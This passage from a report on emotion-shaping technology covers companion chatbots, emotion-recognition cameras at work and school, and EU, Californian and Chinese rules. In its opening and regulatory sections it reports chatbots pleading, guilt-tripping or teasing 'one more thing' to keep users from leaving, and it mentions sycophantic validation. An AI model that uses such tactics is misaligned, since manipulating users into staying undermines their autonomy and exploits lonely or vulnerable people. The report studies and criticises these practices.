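People don't seem to have gained much from those seconds. Among 250 people who wrote back after a manipulative reply, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, and more than two-fifths were polite about it. One told the pleading chatbot, "You have been more than enough." In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the promise of "one more thing" made participants more curious but did not make them expect to enjoy the conversation any more. The promise worked equally well after five minutes of chat and after fifteen. Curiosity explained why people stayed after that promise, and anger led some people to write back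 and object. Guilt did not explain why people stayed, even when the chatbot pleaded.

The study did not measure whether anyone was worse off afterwards. Participants were paid and had no history with the chatbot, so it is unclear how the same messages would affect someone who has confided in a companion chatbot for a year. That person might feel real guilt, or might have learned to ignore the pleading. Teenagers, who use these apps a great deal, did not take part.

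The last column of the table shows that customers dislike the cruder tactics, which gives companies a reason to avoid them. Companies have no such reason to avoid the teaser, because it kept people longest without making them more inclined to quit. People rated the teaser as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but apparently didn't mind. Competition between apps may therefore eliminate cruder tactics such as begging while the teaser stays in use.

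A chatbot that role-plays grabbing someone's arm hides nothing, so it isn't manipulative by Susser and colleagues' definition, yet this was the reply people resented most. Klenk's account fits this case better, because none of the five replies gives the user a good reason to stay.

### Who decides that a person should feel better?

Removing the profit motive would still leave the problem of paternalism, which means overriding or sidestepping someone's judgement for their own good. Suppose a charity gives people a wristband meant to calm them whenever their pulse rises. The charity means well, but it has decided for them that they ought to be calm. Even if they benefit, that doesn't settle whether the charity was right to do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if benefit were enough, the argument over well-meant nudges would already be over.

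One reason for caution is that an unpleasant feeling can fit the situation. Grief fits a death, whether or not it achieves anything. Some philosophers who see manipulation as a kind of trickery include tricking people into emotions that don't fit their circumstances. They usually have unwarranted guilt or jealousy in mind, but unwarranted cheerfulness should count too.

An unpleasant feeling can be useful. Suppose a tenant is furious every morning because her landlord has ignored a broken boiler for a month, and a wristband reliably calms her down. Her improved mood scores would make the wristband look successful in a mood study, but she might have rung the council if she had stayed angry.

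*From Regulation to Support* (Liu, Zhuo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 53 studies of technology that addresses people's emotions in care settings, such as chronic illness, dementia and autism. Twelve of the studies aimed to reduce negative or intense emotions, and seven aimed to increase positive feelings or motivation. Researchers seldom checked whether people wanted to feel more cheerful, and they designed only three of the devices meant to cheer people up with the people who would use them.

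Some of the devices had effects their designers had not foreseen. One wearable stroked its user slowly to relieve anxiety. In competitive situations, the stroking came across as consolation, which a person can reasonably take to mean that they have already lost, and it reinforced users' sense of being weak.

Liu and colleagues propose "emotion support" as an alternative to "emotion regulation". Emotion support means helping people express and understand their feelings, and accepting that these may be mixed or may change, rather than trying to change them towards some ideal. For example, one system let children with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) show several emotions at once by combining emoji on a display at home. Another offered young women with cancer who had to make decisions about their fertility videos of other patients, along with assurance that their feelings could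 change from one stage to the next.

Liu and colleagues accept that regulation is appropriate when people have a clear idea of how they want to feel. They recommend support mainly for situations that people cannot choose or escape, such as an incurable illness. Their review classified the studies' aims rather than their results, so it doesn't show that support leaves people better off. A severely depressed person may learn nothing from seven weeks of despair and may badly want the feeling to go away. Support from a chatbot can also become sycophancy if it validates the judgement behind a feeling as well as the feeling itself.

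Acting on signs of distress is also risky. *The Ethics of Digital Well-Being* (Burr, Taddeo and Floridi, 2020) discusses software that searches patients' social media posts for suicidal thoughts so that clinicians can step in. Writing such a post can be therapeutic, and the software may not be able to tell that from an emergency. A mistaken intervention could violate the patient's privacy and discourage them from writing at all. But missing a real emergency could be fatal, so some paternalism is easy to defend here, though it is much harder to defend when someone is just in a bad mood.

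### Choosing to feel different

People often change their own moods deliberately. They play loud music before a match, ring a friend who always makes them laugh, or take tablets for anxiety. These methods don't work mainly by giving people reasons to feel differently, but it would be strange to say that using them makes people less in charge of their lives. A woman who sets a wristband to pulse slowly before her wedding speech is also choosing to change her own feelings, and forbidding this would be more paternalistic than allowing it.

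On this view, informed consent makes affective technology something people use rather than something done to them. Users need to know that the product is meant to change how they feel, roughly how it works, and who earns money from it. They also need to be able to refuse it and to stop using it. Most of these conditions held for the visitors who queued for the Augsburg mirror, but none hold for a customer in a fitting room where the mirror secretly adds a smile to their reflection.

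The evidence in earlier sections gives little reason to think that telling people would spoil the effect, though companies might raise this objection. Players enjoyed a computer's flattery even when they knew it was empty, and posing a smile did more for people who had some idea of the study's purpose. An altered reflection might work less well on someone who knows about it, but consent matters most when a feeling depends on the person not knowing its cause.

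Manipulation may also damage autonomy less than its critics assume. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so experiments are needed to determine whether manipulative technology reduces autonomy. A single incident, such as staying 80 seconds longer to hear "one more thing", does seem to leave a person autonomous.

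However, ticking a box is weak evidence of consent. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026) argues that "surface consent" does not show that a decision is the user's own. Better evidence is how the user reached the decision, including whether they had real alternatives and were able to disagree. A warm chatbot can make this harder to judge, because people don't guard against pressure that feels like care. Someone who signs up at two in the morning after a divorce has agreed to the terms, but she probably hasn't thought the decision through.

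### Does consent last?

A user who gives well-informed consent on the first day, and agrees to every conversation after that, may still not have agreed to their combined effect over a year. Suppose each evening with an AI companion makes a man 1 per cent less inclined to ring a friend. He would not notice the change from one evening to the next, but after 100 evenings his inclination would have fallen to about 37 per cent of what it was (0.99¹⁰⁰).

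*Affective AI Safety* (2026) calls one version of this "affective self-alienation". A person's emotional responses gradually drift from what she cared about before and come to reflect how the system has shaped them, but they still feel like her own. The loss is hard for her to see because the feelings that would have made her mind it have also changed. *Situating Vulnerability* describes a similar drift in decisions, in which a user stops working out her own reasons and stops consulting people who might disagree.

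Both papers describe a possibility but do not measure how often it happens. The four-week ChatGPT trial may contain an example, as daily personal conversations shifted people's preferences from humans towards AI. If that shift is real, asking users at the end of the month whether they want to continue is a poor check, because the conversations have already influenced their answer.

Parenthood, university and long friendships all change people in ways they couldn't have agreed to beforehand, and nobody thinks friends should regularly renew their consent. But a friend, unlike a company selling an AI companion, usually has no financial interest in being needed, and changes along with the other person. A company can also alter a companion overnight for millions of users, as Replika and OpenAI have done, so that people who agreed to one product end up using another.

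Medicine offers a more useful comparison. After a patient agrees to start an antidepressant, a good doctor still asks some months later whether it is helping and whether to stop. The doctor doesn't earn more if the patient continues. An app could include a similar review, preferably by someone other than the seller, and make leaving as easy as joining.

The review would work better if users wrote down at the start what they would consider a bad sign. A woman might write, "I've stopped ringing my sister." If she reads this three months later and it has come true, she can decide whether she minds. The app may not be to blame, and she may have good reasons for not ringing.

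## What changes when feelings are read and shaped at work, at school, in shops and at home?

In 2021, the Financial Times reported that a Canon subsidiary in Beijing had installed cameras that let workers enter rooms or book meetings only if they smiled. Canon said it wanted to create a positive atmosphere. Sony's refrigerator also rewards a smile, by opening more smoothly, but its user can switch off the camera. Employees can't as easily avoid the office cameras, because they still have to get to meetings.

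Both devices detect the same mouth movement, but they differ in who chose them, who can refuse them and who benefits. It also matters where the pictures of people's faces go and what anyone concludes from them.

### Compliments that advertise

IKEA UK tried out a "motivational mirror" in its Wembley store. A motion sensor detected customers, and the mirror spoke and displayed messages such as "suits you sir", according to Retail Week. IKEA justified the mirror with a survey it had commissioned. In the survey, 49 per cent of Britons said they got no compliments in an average week, and 38 per cent said a single positive comment would make them smile, according to 10News' *IKEA's new mirror pays compliments to those standing before it*. The survey suggests that many people would welcome a compliment, but it is not evidence that compliments from a mirror do them lasting good.

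Bimbo Brasil, a food company, used a person rather than software to compliment women passing a mirror. Aslan and colleagues report that a woman in a nearby car spoke the compliments into a microphone, and speakers beside the mirror played them. The company then offered the women a free sample of its new product. The compliments were arguably more sincere than most machine praise, because someone had looked at each woman and chosen the words. But a woman who thought she was dealing with a mirror would not have known that a stranger was watching her and was there to sell something.

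Nobody had asked for either mirror, and both companies wanted publicity. But customers could walk past without losing anything, so the mirrors were fairly harmless for most people, even if they did little good.

The museum mirror in Augsburg sold nothing, but it collected more data. After visitors consented and entered the room, it recorded video of each interaction and sent pictures to Microsoft for analysis. One participant in the earlier laboratory study had complained that their privacy was violated. A mirror can say "suits you sir" after detecting only that someone is there, but it has to analyse a face to compliment a beard. People most trusted compliments that were personal and earnest, and these also require the most data.

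Microsoft has since withdrawn much of what the mirror relied on. In 2022, it announced it would retire the features that detected gender, hair, facial hair and smiles, along with those that inferred emotions. It cited privacy and the lack of scientific agreement about what emotions are.

### Scoring a shop assistant's smile

In July 2024, the Japanese supermarket chain Aeon announced that about 240 shops would use a camera terminal called Smile-kun, or "Mr Smile", to train staff. According to IoTBiz's trade article *【イオン】笑顔・発声トレーニングAI端末「スマイルくん」を導入し、従業員のスキルアップを実現*, an employee greets the terminal, which scores their smile on a 100-step scale and rates the volume, clarity and pitch of their voice. Good scores earn points, and enough points take the employee up a level, as in a video game.

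Aeon first tested the terminal in eight shops with about 3,400 staff. Over three months, undercover assessors found that staff smiled at and greeted customers about 1.6 times as often as before. Without similar shops that had no terminal, it is hard to know how much of the change came from the software and how much from managers making clear that they wanted more smiles. The trial also measured only the service customers received. Neither IoTBiz nor Lu (2024), in *Japan supermarket chain uses AI to gauge staff smiles, speech tones*, mentions any attempt to find out how employees felt.

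Workers who have to fake a smile could feel worse for it. The sociologist Arlie Hochschild called managing one's feelings as part of a job "emotional labour". In 2011, Ute Hülsheger and Anna Schewe pooled 95 studies of it and found that workers who put on expressions they did not feel tended to have poorer well-being. These are correlations, and exhausted workers may have to fake more of their smiles. In experiments, posing a smile made people slightly happier, but they held it for five seconds and had no customers to deal with, so the same may not be true at work.

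Lu cites a union survey of 30,000 Japanese workers in services and other sectors, nearly half of whom reported harassment by customers. One critic called a compulsory standard smile another form of customer harassment. Aeon's stated goal was to "standardise staff members' smiles and satisfy customers to the maximum".

The terminal analyses faces on the device, so pictures need not go to an outside server, but the scores still go into a central database. Managers can follow each person's progress, compare shops and departments, and praise the top scorers. An employee who would rather not take part is therefore easy to spot, even if nobody formally requires her to.

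### Cameras in the classroom

In 2018, a high school in Hangzhou, China, tried out cameras that scanned pupils every 30 seconds. According to press reports at the time, software sorted their expressions into seven categories, including happy, sad, angry and neutral, and recorded what they were doing, such as writing or leaning on the desk. The vice-principal said that the system kept no images and stored its data on a local server. One pupil said he no longer dared to let his attention wander.

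The school chose the system, a technology company sold it, and the pupils could not leave. Any gain in attention may have come from fear of being caught, which is a poor basis for enjoying a subject. Rosalind Picard's imaginary piano teacher also watched a pupil's face, but it used signs of frustration to change its own teaching. If those signs went into a report on the pupil instead, the pupil would have a reason to hide them.

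The number of readings also makes errors certain. Scanning 40 pupils every 30 seconds during a 40-minute lesson produces 3,200 readings. If 95 per cent were correct, the software would still misread pupils 160 times. Real accuracy is probably much lower.

### Can software tell how someone feels?

Emotion recognition software infers a person's emotion from their face, voice, body signals or text. When it uses the face, it first identifies an expression, such as a scowl, and then infers a feeling, such as anger. Software has become good at the first step, but the accuracy of the second depends on how closely expressions match feelings.

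Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues, who came from different sides of the debate over whether faces reveal emotions, reviewed more than a thousand studies in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019). They concluded that the link between facial expressions and emotions is too weak for anyone to tell what a person feels from the face alone. People scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but Barrett says they do so less than 30 per cent of the time. They also scowl when concentrating, confused or suffering from indigestion. How people express a feeling varies between cultures and situations, and from one occasion to the next.

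Suppose two pupils in a class of 40 are angry. If 30 per cent of angry pupils scowl, and 5 per cent of the others scowl because they are thinking hard, the expected numbers of scowling pupils are:

- angry pupils: 2 × 0.30 = 0.6
- other pupils: 38 × 0.05 = 1.9

Only about a quarter of the scowls (0.6 out of 2.5) then come from angry pupils. A camera that recognised scowls perfectly would still be wrong about three-quarters of the pupils it labelled angry, and it would miss most of the anger.

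The main evidence on the other side comes from a 2021 study in *Nature* by Alan Cowen and colleagues, who used software to analyse six million online videos from 144 countries. They reported that 16 kinds of facial expression tended to appear in similar contexts, such as weddings or sporting events, around the world. This suggests that expressions are not arbitrary. But teachers and employers want to know what individuals feel, and judging that from a pattern across millions of videos could still produce many mistakes.

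Damien Dupré and colleagues (2020) tested eight commercial programs on 937 videos of faces expressing six emotions. The programs were 48 to 62 per cent accurate, compared with about 17 per cent for guessing. The best came close to human observers on posed expressions, but all did worse on spontaneous ones. More recent AI models can label actors' photographs about as well as people can. But the correct answer in such a test is the emotion the actor was told to show, so a high score is little evidence that the model can tell what people feel. Feelings are even harder to read where staff are trained to smile, because a practised smile is weaker evidence of happiness.

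Emotion-recognition systems also make more errors with some groups than with others. In 2018, Lauren Rhue ran photographs of 400 professional basketball players through two commercial programs. Both assigned more negative emotions to Black players than to white players, and one rated Black players as angrier even when they smiled just as much. Eugenia Kim and colleagues (2021) tested four commercial systems and found that all were most accurate for young adults and least accurate for older adults, which is a concern for devices meant to keep older people company.

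The harm from an error depends on who acts on it. The balding visitor whose hair the museum mirror complimented could walk away from a bad moment. If software wrongly labels a cashier hostile or a pupil bored, neither can easily prove what they were feeling. The cashier may lose a promotion, and the pupil may get a worrying letter sent home.

More accurate software would reduce these harms but create another. People at work or school sometimes need to be annoyed with a manager or bored by a lesson without anyone knowing, and a camera that read emotions perfectly would take that privacy away. This is a reason to object to emotion recognition in these places even if it makes no mistakes.

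### Devices that live with people

At home, a device often affects someone other than the person who bought it. Moxie was a robot for children aged about five to ten that held conversations, responded to facial expressions and gave encouragement. Parents paid around $800 for it, and their children made friends with it. In December 2024, its maker, Embodied, announced that it was closing after a funding round failed. Moxie depended on the company's servers, so parents had to prepare their children for the robot to stop talking.

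A child can refuse such a robot in one sense, by ignoring it. But a young child cannot judge what a company might do with recordings of their face and voice, or know that the company behind their robot friend could go out of business. Parents can judge these things a little better, though they may also have their own reasons for wanting the robot, such as getting half an hour of quiet.

An older person living alone may have had even less choice. New York State's Office for the Aging has given many older residents ElliQ, a tabletop robot that starts conversations and offers encouragement. The robot is free and people can turn it down, so the offer itself imposes little on them. They would have less freedom to refuse if relatives visited less because the robot was there, or if a care agency made accepting it a condition of other help. The evidence on whether AI companions relieve loneliness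 is too mixed to justify pressuring anyone to accept one.

### What European law bans at work and at school

The European Union's AI Act has banned AI that infers emotions in workplaces and educational institutions since 2 February 2025. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. *Recital 44*, part of the law's preamble, gives two main reasons for the ban. One is weak science, including "limited reliability" and lack of specificity. Reliability and specificity are among the standards that Barrett and colleagues used. The other reason is the imbalance of power between employers and staff, or schools and pupils.

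The ban has a narrow exception for medical or safety purposes, such as therapy. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in February 2025, general monitoring of employees' stress does not qualify, so a company cannot avoid the ban by calling such monitoring a well-being programme. Software that detects tiredness in pilots or drivers does not need this exception, because the Act treats fatigue as a physical state rather than an emotion.

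The guidelines distinguish expressions from emotions, so concluding that someone is happy counts as emotion recognition, but observing that they are smiling does not. A broadcaster may count how often its newsreaders smile at the camera, but it may not use software to infer that a newsreader is unhappy because they don't smile.

By this test, Canon's cameras and Aeon's terminal would probably escape the ban if they were in Europe, because they need only detect a smile. This is odd, because the ban protects workers from software that infers their feelings but not from employers who use software to make them smile. However, the Commission says companies cannot avoid the ban by referring to "attitudes" instead of emotions. Lu describes Aeon's terminal as rating service attitude, so a company that sold it on that basis in Europe would risk breaching the ban.

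Another gap is that the ban covers only inferences from biometric data, such as a face or voice, so it does not apply to software that guesses a worker's mood from the content of emails. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* points out that it is also unclear whether the ban covers systems that infer emotion only as a secondary function, such as a program that transcribes meetings and also labels the speakers' emotions. The guidelines are not binding, according to *Prohibited practices* by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, so courts may interpret the ban differently.

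### What it allows elsewhere

Outside work and education, the Act permits emotion recognition but classes it as high-risk. Companies will have to meet requirements such as risk management, data quality and human oversight. These rules were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the new start date as 2 December 2027.

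Since 2 August 2026, any organisation that uses emotion recognition has had to tell everyone exposed to it, including children, by the time they are first exposed. The same duty applies to biometric categorisation, which means sorting people by features such as age or sex. In its guidelines, the European Commission (2026) gives the example of a notice at each entrance to an exhibition room where a camera assigns visitors to age groups. The museum mirror would probably need such a notice today, since it sorted visitors by gender and hair colour.

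The notice doesn't have to explain why the system is there, although data protection law may require that separately. Giving notice also doesn't make an unlawful system lawful. A sign at the door is less useful to a customer whose village has only one supermarket. The duty applies only to professional use, so someone who installs an emotion-reading mirror at home doesn't have to tell guests about it under the Act.

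The Act also bans some manipulation, but only when all of these conditions hold:

1. An AI system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. The aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. They therefore take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

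The last condition excludes most of what this report has described. A companion app that keeps someone chatting for another 80 seconds has manipulated them by most definitions, but hasn't done them significant harm. The same tactics could break the law if they kept a suicidal teenager from seeking help. A related ban, which doesn't list loneliness, covers AI that exploits people's age, disability or social or economic situation, again only where significant harm is likely.

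The table applies these rules to practices in Europe. Several of the answers are interpretations that no court has tested.

| Practice | Position in the EU in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Software that labels pupils or staff as sad or angry | Banned, except for medical or safety reasons |
| Door or terminal that requires staff to smile | Probably outside the emotion ban; high-risk rules from December 2027 if it evaluates staff |
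| Shop camera that infers customers' emotions | Allowed with notice; high-risk rules from December 2027 |
| Mirror that compliments people on their hair or beard | Allowed, probably with notice |
| Fitting-room mirror that secretly adds a smile | Shop probably has to disclose the altered image |
| Chatbot that infers sadness from typed messages | Outside the rules on emotion recognition |
| Chatbot that pleads with users not to leave | Banned only if significant harm is likely |

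The fitting-room mirror comes under a rule on deepfakes, which are AI-made or AI-altered images, sound or video that resemble real people or things and falsely appear authentic. According to the Commission, the rule applies even if the shop doesn't intend to deceive anyone. Minor cosmetic adjustments don't count, but a shop that installed the mirror to make customers look happier would struggle to argue that the smile is minor.

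### Companion chatbots in California and China

California's companion chatbot law, Senate Bill 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It regulates chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations, rather than the reading of emotions. If a reasonable person might take the chatbot for a human, the operator must make clear that it is AI. Operators must also have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to crisis services. When they know a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that the user should take a break. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

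These duties address the gravest risks but don't cover everyday flattery. They wouldn't stop a chatbot from telling a user he was right to shout at his sister, or from pleading with him to keep chatting. An early version of the bill would have required operators to take steps against unpredictable rewards and attempts to increase engagement, but legislators removed that requirement before the bill passed. The reminders may not help much either, since people can enjoy praise and comfort from something they know is a machine.

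The Cyberspace Administration of China went further in its draft rules for human-like AI services, published in December 2025. Under the draft, providers could not design services to replace users' social contact or make users dependent. They would have to watch for signs of excessive dependence, remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use, and have a person take over when a user explicitly mentions suicide. Minors would need a guardian's consent to use emotional companionship services. Providers could not offer older people services that imitate their relatives.

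One provision addresses companionship services that plead with users who say goodbye. It would require these services to offer an easy way out and to stop promptly when a user asks to leave. An inspector could easily check this by saying goodbye and seeing what happens. The duty to detect dependence is more troubling, because a company can do that only by monitoring how its users feel and behave. A rule meant to protect users would therefore give the company a reason to collect more intimate data about them.

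The rules with the widest coverage are voluntary. In 2024, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that writes technical standards, published standard 7014 on "emulated empathy". It sets out ethical considerations for systems that identify, measure, respond to or simulate emotions and similar states, including smile terminals, chatbots and robot pets, whether or not they use biometric data. A school or care home could make compliance a condition of buying a device, which would give its pupils or residents some protection where the law gives none.
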